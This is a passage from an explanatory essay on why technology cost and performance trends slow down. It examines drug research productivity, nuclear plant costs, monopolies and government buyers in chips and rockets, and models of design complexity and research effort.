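Suppose the delay grows from two years to ten over two decades, which makes $\delta$ equal to 0.4. A technology that improves by 10 per cent a year will then seem to improve by about 6 per cent. Once the delay settles at ten years, the apparent rate returns to 10 per cent. Extra equipment likewise raises the cost once, and the cost can then fall again from the higher level. A regulatory stall that lasts for decades therefore requires rules that keep tightening, or a side effect that keeps growing, such as the loss of sales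 that would have paid for further development.

A rule may also have benefits that the trend metric leaves out. Suppose a safety system adds $100 million to the cost of a reactor and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by one in 10,000. Over 40 years it prevents $200 million in expected damage, but a chart of construction costs shows only the added $100 million.

### Fewer new drugs per research dollar

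In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues named a long decline in the productivity of drug research "Eroom's law" (Eroom is Moore spelled backwards). They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that this ratio fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years.

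Approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing. Companies spend most of the money years before approval, but allowing for this delay hardly changes how fast approvals per unit of spending decline. If spending grows by 8 per cent a year, dividing approvals by the spending of ten years earlier roughly doubles every figure. A more serious weakness is that the metric counts every approval equally, although most new drugs offer marginal gains and a few are enormously valuable. Scannell also notes that an approval today is not the same thing as one in the 1960s.

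The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem is that each new drug competes with a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, as a new song would if all the old hits were free.
- The "cautious regulator" problem is that each drug scandal tightens requirements, which rarely loosen again.
- "Throw money at it" is the habit of answering problems with more staff and bigger budgets.
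- The "basic research–brute force" bias is overconfidence in molecular biology and mass screening as ways to find drugs that work in people.

Only the second cause has regulation in its name, and Scannell now thinks that name is a little unfair because regulators probably reflect what society expects. Doctors in the 1950s treated many patients as "experimental material", and few people would want to go back to that.

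The first cause can raise the cost of research even if no regulator changes a rule. Generic copies of a drug often settle at about 10 per cent of the branded price, and their share of US prescriptions rose from around a third in 1994 to over 90 per cent. A new drug for the same disease has to offer a visible advantage over them, and small advantages are expensive to prove. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference it must detect. If 30 per cent of patients recover untreated and 50 per cent recover on the first drug for a disease, that drug's trial has to detect a difference of 20 points. If 55 per cent recover on a second drug, a trial comparing it with the first has to detect a difference of 5 points, which takes about 16 times as many patients.

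### How well laboratory tests predict

The tools of drug research improved enormously during the decline. By one estimate, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make per year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation for why this did not help. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its ranking of candidates and a later, more definitive ranking, such as one based on results in patients. In their model, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested.

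A simplified version of the model shows how. If drug quality and test scores both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best-scoring candidate is

$$\rho \, m(N)$$

where $\rho$ is the predictive validity and $m(N)$ is the expected highest value among $N$ random draws, in standard deviations. It is 3.24 for a thousand candidates, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.38 for a hundred thousand. A test with a validity of 0.6 therefore finds a candidate 1.94 standard deviations above average among a thousand. With a validity of 0.5, researchers need ten thousand candidates to do as well. At lower validities the difference is larger still, and a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 takes about a hundred times as many candidates to make up.

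Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen, because good tests are needed less once they have led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal models are poor predictors of what works in people.

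This would explain a long decline even if the rules had not tightened, but it is a hypothesis, because researchers can rarely tell how valid a model is until many of the drug candidates it selected have succeeded or failed in patients. It also overlaps with the regulatory explanation. Tests in patients are the most valid, so stricter limits on early experiments with patients push researchers towards less valid ones.

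### Since 2010

The decline in drugs per research dollar stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found a modest rise in this ratio and a fall in eligible patients per drug, partly because companies had turned to rare diseases. If approvals double and each drug suits half as many people, the same number of people could benefit. In his later conversation with Lubroth, Scannell describes the ratio as flat since 2010. He thinks genetics has helped most with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause, because researchers can build fairly valid models of them.

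Recent approvals are well above the old range. SCI, a chemical industry society, gives the yearly totals from 2021 to 2025 as 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* that 25 of the 46 drugs in 2025 had orphan status, which is for rare diseases. In *FDA News Recap*, Brooks (2026) counts 22 new therapies in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

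Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency had still not recovered in November from a mass departure of staff in 2025. A shortage of reviewers can slow approvals even when the rules stay the same. Slower reviews should show up in the yearly count of approvals fairly soon, but if they discourage companies from starting new projects, that effect could take a decade to appear.

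Developing a drug still cost an average of 2.23 billion dollars in 2024 across 20 large companies, according to Deloitte's *Be brave, be bold* (2025). These companies' expected return rose from 5.9 per cent in 2024 to 7.0 per cent in 2025, but Deloitte attributes the upward trend to a few drugs, mainly for obesity and diabetes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that research in general has become more productive.

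### Nuclear plants that got dearer with practice

US nuclear plants became more expensive to build as the industry built more of them, although it had expected costs to fall. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the "overnight" cost of 107 US plants. This measure excludes interest, so it omits part of the cost of delay. They estimate a learning rate of −115 per cent, meaning that the cost more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. Because an average could hide improvement in particular designs, they also looked separately at the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

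Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in reactor construction costs, even though the reactor design in the data stayed the same. These figures come from a government database, whose compilers blamed the spread of safety rules, design changes during construction, the resulting rework, and low morale.

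Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied one component, the containment building, in detail. This steel and concrete structure contains radioactive material during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on the site, and another 30 per cent to research and design changes. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance, which no rule directly required.

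The 30 per cent figure may understate the effect of regulation, because safety was one aim of the design changes. The newest containment relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, and its steel shell is five times as thick as the old one. The database's compilers also traced the low morale to the rules, whereas Eash-Gates and colleagues count morale separately from regulation.

There is also evidence on the other side. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27 per cent of their unproductive time, which looks more like a result of bad management than of safety requirements. The 30 per cent figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what caused each slowdown. Direct spending on the containment was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the shares for a whole plant could be quite different.

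### Telling regulation from other causes

If American rules drove up American reactor costs, countries with other rules should have different records. Costs rose in France too, though earlier research found savings there when the same firm built the same model several times. South Korea has reported falling costs, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that South Korea, Japan and China have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. This suggests that reactors do not have to get more expensive, but there is little independently checked cost data from these countries. South Korea also differs from the United States in its wages, its builders and how steadily it has kept building. The comparison hardly works for drugs, because companies usually develop a drug once for the whole world.

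Dates are more informative when rules change suddenly. The amount of steel and concrete that American nuclear workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Construction work in general was also becoming less productive, so an analyst has to subtract that change:

$$\text{effect} = (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

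where $N$ is productivity in nuclear construction and $C$ is productivity in construction as a whole. Over the years that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, $C$ fell by about 14 per cent and $N$ fell five to six times as quickly. The general trend therefore accounts for no more than about a fifth of the nuclear decline. The remainder is specific to nuclear work, but that does not make all of it regulatory, since the accident also changed public opinion and the behaviour of managers. Nuclear costs had been rising before 1979 as well.

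The same method counts against regulation as the original cause of Eroom's law. The decline runs from 1950, but Congress did not require companies to prove that their drugs work until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. The law may still have made the decline steeper, but a single line fitted to sixty years of data would hide that change. Some drugs approved in the 1950s would also have failed the later test, so part of the fall comes from counting only drugs that met a stricter standard.

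The best comparison is between versions or parts of a technology that face different rules but share the same wages, suppliers and science. For supersonic flight, the ocean routes that the ban left open allowed such a comparison. In a nuclear plant, the turbine generator generally faces lighter safety rules than the containment, yet Eash-Gates and colleagues list both among the three components that added most to indirect costs, which seems to count against regulation as the cause. However, they had to divide indirect costs using a formula based on each component's share of labour, materials, equipment and safety-related spending, so the result partly reflects the formula. Records of the hours that engineers and supervisors spent on each building would be much better evidence.

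### What forecasters could have noticed

The government's nuclear cost database, last updated in 1988, already recorded rising indirect costs and falling productivity. Forecasts for later reactors took little account of either. One international guideline assumes that costs will fall by 6 per cent with each doubling of capacity after the first 8 gigawatts. Three doublings would cut costs by 17 per cent at that rate, but would multiply them by about ten at the historical American rate. The forecasts covered the reactor itself but left out most of the work on the construction site. At two recent American projects, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

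Early warnings about drug research had little effect. *Nature* published an article in 1980 on what was slowing drug innovation, and another in 1982 on the possibility of "an end to the search for new drugs". At a rate of one halving every nine years, productivity had fallen about tenfold between 1950 and 1982, and it then fell about tenfold again. Taken literally, the 1982 warning was a false alarm, because drug approvals continued and later doubled. In 1997, some observers celebrated progress against AIDS as a return to the golden age of drug discovery, but the decline continued for more than a decade.

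Companies had little financial reason to worry, because growing profits covered the rising cost of research. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, and financial returns on research did not start to fall until around 2000. Someone watching those returns would have seen no sign of trouble for half a century. The number of drugs per research dollar was falling decades earlier, but nobody could tell from that figure whether regulators, cheap generics or poor laboratory models were responsible.

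## Do monopolies and single buyers stop technologies from improving?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether a company without rivals stops trying to improve, and the evidence does not settle the question in general. Critics of the American electric utilities blamed monopoly for the plateau in steam plants. Progress seems to suffer most where a newcomer with a better product has nobody to sell it to, which can happen under a monopoly or in a market with a single buyer, such as the market for missiles.

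### Theories of monopoly and innovation

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because part of its new profit only replaces profit it already earns. Suppose people buy $100 - p$ units of a product at a price of $p$ dollars, and an invention lowers the cost of each unit from 60 dollars to 50. A monopolist charging the most profitable price earns 400 dollars before the invention and 625 after it, a gain of 225. In a competitive market, the price before the invention is 60 dollars and nobody makes a profit. An inventor there can sell about 40 units at just under 60 dollars and make about 10 dollars on each, a gain of about 400.

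This result assumes that the monopolist is safe from competition. If a newcomer might get the invention and undercut the monopolist, the monopolist earns 625 dollars with the invention and nothing without it. It then has more reason to invest than the newcomer, who would still earn only 400 dollars. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982.

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large profits pay for research. In the example, the competitive firms make no profit until one of them has the invention, so they would have to borrow to look for it.

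Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the opposing effects in 2005. When rivals have equally good technology, tougher competition pushes them to innovate to escape it. When one firm is far ahead, tougher competition shrinks the profit a laggard could make by catching up, so the laggard tries less. In their model, the first effect dominates when competition is weak and the second when it is intense, so innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. They found this shape in British industries, using profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, call that evidence suggestive and say that studies across industries have given mixed support to all of these theories. The inverted U is also little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which side of the peak an industry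 is on.

### Intel and Bell

Goettler and Gordon instead studied a single industry, personal computer processors, in which Intel and its smaller rival AMD made 95 per cent of sales. They built a model of the two firms and their customers, and adjusted it until it reproduced average prices, market shares and rates of improvement from 1993 to 2004. When they removed AMD from the model, prices rose by 50 per cent and processors improved 4.2 per cent faster.

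In the model, Intel would keep innovating as a monopolist because processors do not wear out, so it would have to compete with the chips it had already sold. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases were replacements. Higher prices would also make each upgrade more profitable. The result reverses if more customers are first-time buyers, or if buyers care more about speed and less about price. It is also a calculation about a hypothetical market, not an observed one.

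In any case, the effect on the trend is tiny. Performance doubled about every seven quarters, and a 4.2 per cent higher rate of improvement would have shortened that time by less than a month. AMD had caught up with Intel by the middle of 2000, a few years before clock speeds stopped rising, so a lack of competition is a poor explanation for that stall.

The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, was a much more complete monopoly. Its local companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from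 other companies. It found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

According to the working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), the settlement freed 7,820 patents, and citations to them by other companies rose by 17 per cent in the first five years. The rise was 32 per cent for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 per cent for large, old companies. In telephone equipment, free patents made little difference because Bell's local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so rivals could not reach Bell's customers.

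In 1984 the government separated the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in the fields where Bell had been active with patents in similar fields where it had not. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 31 per cent. Bell's own patenting fell by 24 per cent, but its number of top inventions did not fall. The share of equipment that the local companies bought from Western Electric dropped from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

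Patents are a noisy measure of innovation, and they do not show whether telephone equipment had stopped getting cheaper or better. But the contrast between 1956 and 1984 suggests that access to technology did little for Bell's rivals until they also had access to buyers.

### How a single buyer can freeze a technology

A government that is the only customer can shut out newcomers even when many firms would like to sell to it. Its contracts can also remove the reward for lowering costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays whatever the work costs and adds a fee. If a contractor builds a 100-million-dollar rocket for 80 million, the government keeps the 20 million saved, which the contractor would keep under a fixed-price contract. Governments have a reason to use cost-plus contracts, since few firms would promise a fixed price for something nobody has built before, but these contracts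 are harder to justify for the fiftieth rocket of the same design.

Detailed specifications can also hold a technology back, because a firm with a different idea cannot offer it. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, tested this with US Air Force research awards for small firms. In conventional contests, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open contests, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. Howell and colleagues compared firms ranked just above the award cutoff with firms just below it, because the two groups should otherwise be similar.

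Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 17 per cent. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 9. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, but made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme. Open contests attracted younger firms, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the benefit also appeared among firms that had applied to conventional contests before. Conventional awards led to more patents when their topics were less specific. These were small research contracts, though, and the Air Force could not buy a bomber through an open contest.

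Large programmes give newcomers few chances to enter, and a firm that loses one competition may wait a decade or more for the next. Mergers can then leave the buyer with little choice. Between 1990 and 2000 the five largest American defence contractors increased their share of contract spending from 22 to 31 per cent. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, compared 97 product markets that the same mergers affected to very different degrees. They estimate that when two firms with 10 per cent of a market each merge, the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid rises by 7 percentage points, and the share in cost-plus contracts rises by 5 points.

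Yet Carril and Duggan found no clear increase in what the government paid. They think the government's power as the main customer kept the merged firms from charging more. Their contract data do not include quantities, so they could not calculate the price of each item. A separate analysis of large weapons programmes gave a similar result. The study did not measure whether the products kept improving, and stable costs do not show that they did.

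Shrinking defence budgets after the Cold War were an obvious warning sign of the defence mergers. At a 1993 dinner later called the Last Supper, a senior Pentagon official urged executives to combine their companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the common belief that the mergers would not have happened without the dinner.

### Two decades of flat launch costs

Rockets had government customers from the start. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) used data on 4,405 launches and found that the average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s (in 2024 dollars). The cost then rose slightly and stayed broadly level until the early 1990s.

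According to *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021), most experts in the early 1970s expected launches to soon cost 2,200 dollars per kilogram, and 400 to 600 by the 1980s (in 2015 money). After inflation, the forecast for the 1980s was more than twenty times too low. The Space Shuttle, whose reusability was supposed to make launches cheap, cost over three times as much per kilogram as the average rocket introduced between 1970 and 2000.

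By 1969 the largest rockets could already launch a kilogram for about 5,200 dollars, roughly a third of the average over the next two decades. Few satellites were big enough to fill such a rocket, so this figure understates what most would have cost per kilogram, but it still shows that this plateau was not due to a technical minimum of 20,000 dollars.

*The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) attributes flat launch costs to a lack of competition, but the dates do not fit. Its example is the United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006 by merging their government launch businesses, which left the American military with a single supplier for many of its satellites. Costs had gone flat more than thirty years earlier, and they had stayed flat for two decades while American companies were still competing with each other.

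The merger might even have lowered costs by pooling the two firms' experience. If two firms with the same number of past launches merge, the new firm has twice the experience of either, and NASA's standard assumption for rockets is that costs fall 15 per cent with each doubling. But ULA kept flying both parents' rockets, which limited how much experience it could pool.

The customers' behaviour is a better explanation for the long plateau. During the Cold War, governments used their own countries' rockets whatever they cost, and cared more about reliability than price. The Shuttle needed about 11,000 people for its launch operations alone. Jones cites an Air University report arguing that NASA had little reason to cut those jobs because its political support depended on them.

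NASA changed its approach in 2006 with Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, a programme that paid companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones in developing cargo flights to the International Space Station. One of them, the four-year-old SpaceX, launched its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. Launches cost about 2,700 dollars per kilogram, a seventh of the 1970–2000 average. NASA estimated with its cost model that developing the rocket under traditional contracts would have cost 1,383 million dollars, against an estimated 443 million for SpaceX. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) reports other NASA estimates, of about 390 million for SpaceX and between 1.7 and 4.0 billion for NASA. If NASA's models were right about the hypothetical traditional project, it would have cost roughly three to ten times as much as SpaceX's.

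Fixed prices and a new competitor were not the only reasons costs fell. SpaceX also made most parts itself, put nine identical engines on the rocket, used automated machinery and had young engineers who worked long unpaid hours. Rocketplane Kistler, the other company NASA first chose, had the same kind of contract but failed to raise enough money. Average costs had also begun to fall in the early 1990s, well before SpaceX existed. Terzi's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* attributes faster progress partly to the end of the Cold War and the growth of commercial uses of space.

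### Launch prices since the Falcon 9

By 2025 the average launch cost had fallen to 3,868 dollars per kilogram. It fell by 21 per cent for each doubling of the total payload ever launched. Within a given family of rockets, though, Terzi and Nicoli found that it fell by only about 6 per cent per doubling, or 8 per cent since the Cold War. Over the past three decades, most of the decline came from customers moving to cheaper rockets.

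Moving payload to cheaper rockets lowers the average launch cost only until all of it has moved. Suppose one rocket costs 15,000 dollars per kilogram and another costs 3,000. If three-quarters of all payload moves from the expensive rocket to the cheap one, the average falls from 15,000 to 6,000, although neither rocket has become cheaper. Moving the last quarter lowers the average to 3,000, where it stays until somebody builds a better rocket. Terzi and Nicoli extend the overall curve to project an average of 1,600 dollars per kilogram in 2030 and 300 in 2040, but warn that monopolistic behaviour could slow the decline. Reaching those averages would require new rockets as well as more launches of the present ones.

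Rao (2026), in *Prices and Competition in Vertically Integrated Launch Markets*, finds that the price of a Falcon 9 launch fell by less than 6 per cent in real terms between 2012 and 2026. At NASA's standard learning rate, the cost of a launch would have fallen by about 70 per cent over the same period. SpaceX's costs are not public, so the gap between price and cost is an estimate, but reusing boosters makes a large fall in cost plausible.

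Rao's explanation is that SpaceX is now its own best customer. About three-fifths of Falcon 9 flights carry satellites for Starlink, its internet service. If a launch costs SpaceX $20 million and would bring in $60 million through Starlink, SpaceX earns less by selling that launch to anyone else for under $60 million. A cheaper rocket does not change this as long as launches are scarce. Competitors can then charge high prices too. In Rao's model, those prices can attract new launch companies, while the size of Starlink discourages new satellite networks. SpaceX, which made launches much cheaper as a newcomer in 2010, may therefore now be keeping prices level even as its own costs fall.

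### Early chips and the missile programmes

A dominant buyer can also speed up a technology. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. The first chips were too expensive for almost any civilian use, but the Air Force wanted small, light electronics to guide its Minuteman II missile, and NASA wanted them for the Apollo spacecraft's computer. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the US government bought essentially all integrated circuits in 1962 and 37 per cent of them in 1968. Over those six years, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33, or about 40 per cent a year.

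Chipmakers would probably have found other customers eventually, so these purchases may have brought the trend forward by some years without being necessary to it. Howell and colleagues note that the Pentagon has often been an important early customer for new technology. A defence ministry can tolerate high risks and buy in large quantities if a product works.

The military was less successful when it chose the design. The Army paid for a system of tiny stacked modules and the Air Force paid for "molecular electronics", but neither caught on. Companies came up with the integrated circuit themselves. Chipmakers could also sell to computer manufacturers once prices fell far enough, while there was little commercial demand for rockets until the 1980s. There were many chipmakers, partly because Bell had licensed the transistor freely. Gordon Moore later called the antitrust suit against Bell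 "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry".

### What an observer could have seen

Counting buyers or sellers would have been a poor way to predict stalls in these cases. Integrated circuits kept improving after 1962 even though they had a single buyer then, while the costs of American rockets stayed flat for two decades despite several competing suppliers. High profits are ambiguous as well, since they can pay for research, as Schumpeter thought, or result from a lack of competition.

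Purchasing rules were more informative, and often public. Before 1984, anyone could see that Bell's local companies bought nearly everything from Western Electric. Defence contract records list the share of money awarded after a single bid and the share awarded through cost-plus contracts. These figures show whether a cheaper or better product could win a sale, though a high share of cost-plus contracts can also mean that the work is new and its cost is hard to predict. A more direct sign is that buyers keep paying for an expensive product when a cheaper one exists, as Western governments did with rockets.

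At least one diagnosis of the launch industry was correct fourteen years before the Falcon 9 flew. Wertz and Larson, in a 1996 book that Jones quotes, wrote that "institutional barriers within government and industry" had blocked cheaper launches and that the remedy was an entirely new rocket. They could not have known when those barriers would be removed, because that depended on a NASA programme that did not exist yet and on SpaceX, whose first three rockets failed to reach orbit.

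## Why does progress get harder as a technology grows more complex?

A technology can improve more and more slowly because its parts depend on each other, even when it has eager buyers, light regulation and many competing makers. If engineers give a phone a bigger battery, they may also have to move the circuit board, thicken the case and redesign the cooling. The bigger battery is worth adding only if the phone as a whole is better after these changes.

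McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this problem. A product consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component means changing $d$ components in total, itself and $d-1$ others that depend on it. Inventors proceed by trial and error:

1. They pick a component at random.
2. They redesign it and every component that depends on it, which gives each of them a new random cost.
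3. They keep the new designs if the group as a whole has become cheaper. Otherwise they discard them all.

Suppose each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar. If $d=1$, a component that costs 10 cents has a one in ten chance of getting cheaper at each attempt, and one that costs 5 cents has a one in twenty chance. If $d=5$, five new costs have to be low at the same time, so halving the group's total cost makes the next success $2^5$, or 32, times less likely.

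After many attempts $t$, the cost of the whole product falls roughly as

$$C(t) \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It equals 1 in the example above, which gives these results:

| Components that change together, $d$ | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
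| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 5 | 32 times | 13% |

If attempts rise in step with cumulative production, this relationship is the experience curve, and a $\gamma d$ of 3 gives the familiar learning rate of about 20 per cent. The number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so a product with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part is linked to equally few others.

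### How one group of parts sets the pace

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper when inventors redesign it or another component that it depends on. How fast it improves in the long run depends on the smallest group of components it can change with, because changes to small groups succeed most often. Components that can change only as part of a large group improve most slowly, and their share of the cost grows until they determine how fast the whole product improves.

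Suppose a product costs 100 dollars, half for a stand-alone part and half for a group of four parts that have to change together. Each doubling of attempts halves the cost of the stand-alone part but cuts the cost of the group by only about 16 per cent. The first doubling therefore cuts the total by about 33 per cent, to 67 dollars. After four doublings the total is 28 dollars, of which the group accounts for 25. With further doublings, the learning rate falls towards 16 per cent, about half its initial value, even though the design has not changed.

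Bottlenecks also make progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four components were equally slow to improve, the total cost fell fairly steadily. When a single component was the slowest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, because improvements to that component were rare but large. A flat stretch like those in the history of lamps may therefore be an ordinary wait for the slowest component to improve.

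The model greatly simplifies invention. In it, inventors guess at random and learn nothing from earlier failures, and the links between components never change, though real engineers often make progress by removing links. The model is also hard to test, because nobody can measure $\gamma$ independently and the number of links depends on whether an analyst treats "the fuel system" as one component or two hundred. This makes it hard to predict learning rates from design features.

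### More researchers for the same gain

Research effort can rise even when a technology isn't growing more complex, so the two are easy to confuse. In the model, halving the cost of even a stand-alone part requires doubling the total number of attempts made so far. A company that wants costs to fall by a fixed percentage every year must therefore make more attempts each year, however simple its product is.

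Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much effort a given percentage gain takes. They define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{yearly percentage growth of the metric}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

and usually calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. For medicine, they use the number of scientific papers or clinical trials as the measure of effort, and years of life saved as the measure of progress.

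| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Maize yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Maize yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rose 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Heart disease, all papers | 1968–2011 | rose 5-fold | fell 5-fold |
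| Cancer, all papers | 1975–2006 | rose 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | rose 14-fold | fell 5-fold |

Research productivity nearly always falls, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what counts as research. For chips, it ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under different ways of dividing up large companies' spending. The decline was also not always continuous. Years of life saved per cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006.

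### Disputes over the measure

Much of the criticism is about measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to more than 30 million times its original level. It argues that doubling such a density unsurprisingly takes more people than doubling the original one.

Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of American maize between 1980 and 2008. Like Indian rice yields, maize yields rose by a steady amount each year, and so by a shrinking percentage. Total agricultural research stayed roughly constant, so research productivity fell when measured by percentage growth in yields but held steady when measured in bushels. The same may be true of whole economies, since Jones, López-Salido and Philippon find strong evidence in *Is Growth Additive?* that American productivity grows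 by constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. The distinction matters for economic theory but makes little difference to a forecaster, because people usually state technology trends in percentages or doublings.

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to measuring research productivity as this year's growth divided by this year's effort, because agricultural research can take decades to have its full effect on farms. Knowledge also wears out, as when pests evolve to attack a resistant variety, so part of the effort only prevents yields from falling. If 15 per cent of useful knowledge becomes obsolete every year and researchers add 15 units a year, the stock levels off at 100 units. Productivity then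 stops growing even though each researcher achieves as much as before. They do not deny the basic pattern, and in their own figures for the American economy, productivity growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005.

The newest objection is that slower growth does not mean ideas are harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked the patents of American firms to their research and sales from 1977 onwards. Patents per research dollar rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 per cent got about 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, so they suspect that something else is holding back growth. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, also use patents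 and blame a shortage of research equipment.

These results seriously challenge the economy-wide figures, because regulation or market structure can affect how much an idea raises output. They challenge the result for chips much less, because it uses transistor density itself. A hundred patents might increase density by 10 per cent in one decade and 1 per cent in another. However, as Clancy notes, citing the engineer Henry Kressel, chip research also aims at other improvements, such as lower energy use, which density doesn't measure.

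Twice as many researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, because they duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity still clearly declines if the growth rate of research effort is halved, an adjustment they call extreme. For chips, halving it would reduce the 18-fold fall in productivity to about 4-fold. Clancy reviewed the dispute and found few exceptions to the rule that progress at a constant percentage rate takes ever more effort.

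### When effort stops growing

A trend can therefore look perfectly healthy while it depends on a growing research budget. In the growth model that Bloom and colleagues favour, steady progress follows the rule

$$g = \frac{g_S}{\beta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of the metric, $g_S$ the growth rate of research effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. They estimate $\beta$ at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy. Each doubling of chip density thus raised the effort needed for the next one by only 15 per cent, while each doubling of productivity across the economy raised it more than tenfold. Chip research became so much harder because there were so many doublings.

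The design-complexity model gives an equation of the same form, with $\gamma d$ in place of $\beta$. A more interconnected design should therefore have a higher $\beta$, but so should a technology close to a physical limit, and the estimates cannot distinguish between these causes.

Suppose effort stops growing and stays at its current level. After $t$ years, the metric grows at the rate

$$\frac{g}{1 + g_S\,t}$$

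which is half the old rate after $1/g_S$ years. Effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year, so a freeze would halve the rate of progress in 14 years. If effort had been growing by 50 per cent a year, the same thing would take two years. The value of $\beta$ drops out, so a forecaster needs to know only how fast effort was growing, which is convenient for fields where research gets harder at an unknown rate, as it does for the compute and labour behind AI research.

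### The fighter that would cost the whole defence budget

In 1979 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, showed that the price of American combat aircraft had risen about fourfold every decade since 1910. He extended the trend and predicted, partly as a joke, that in 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft.

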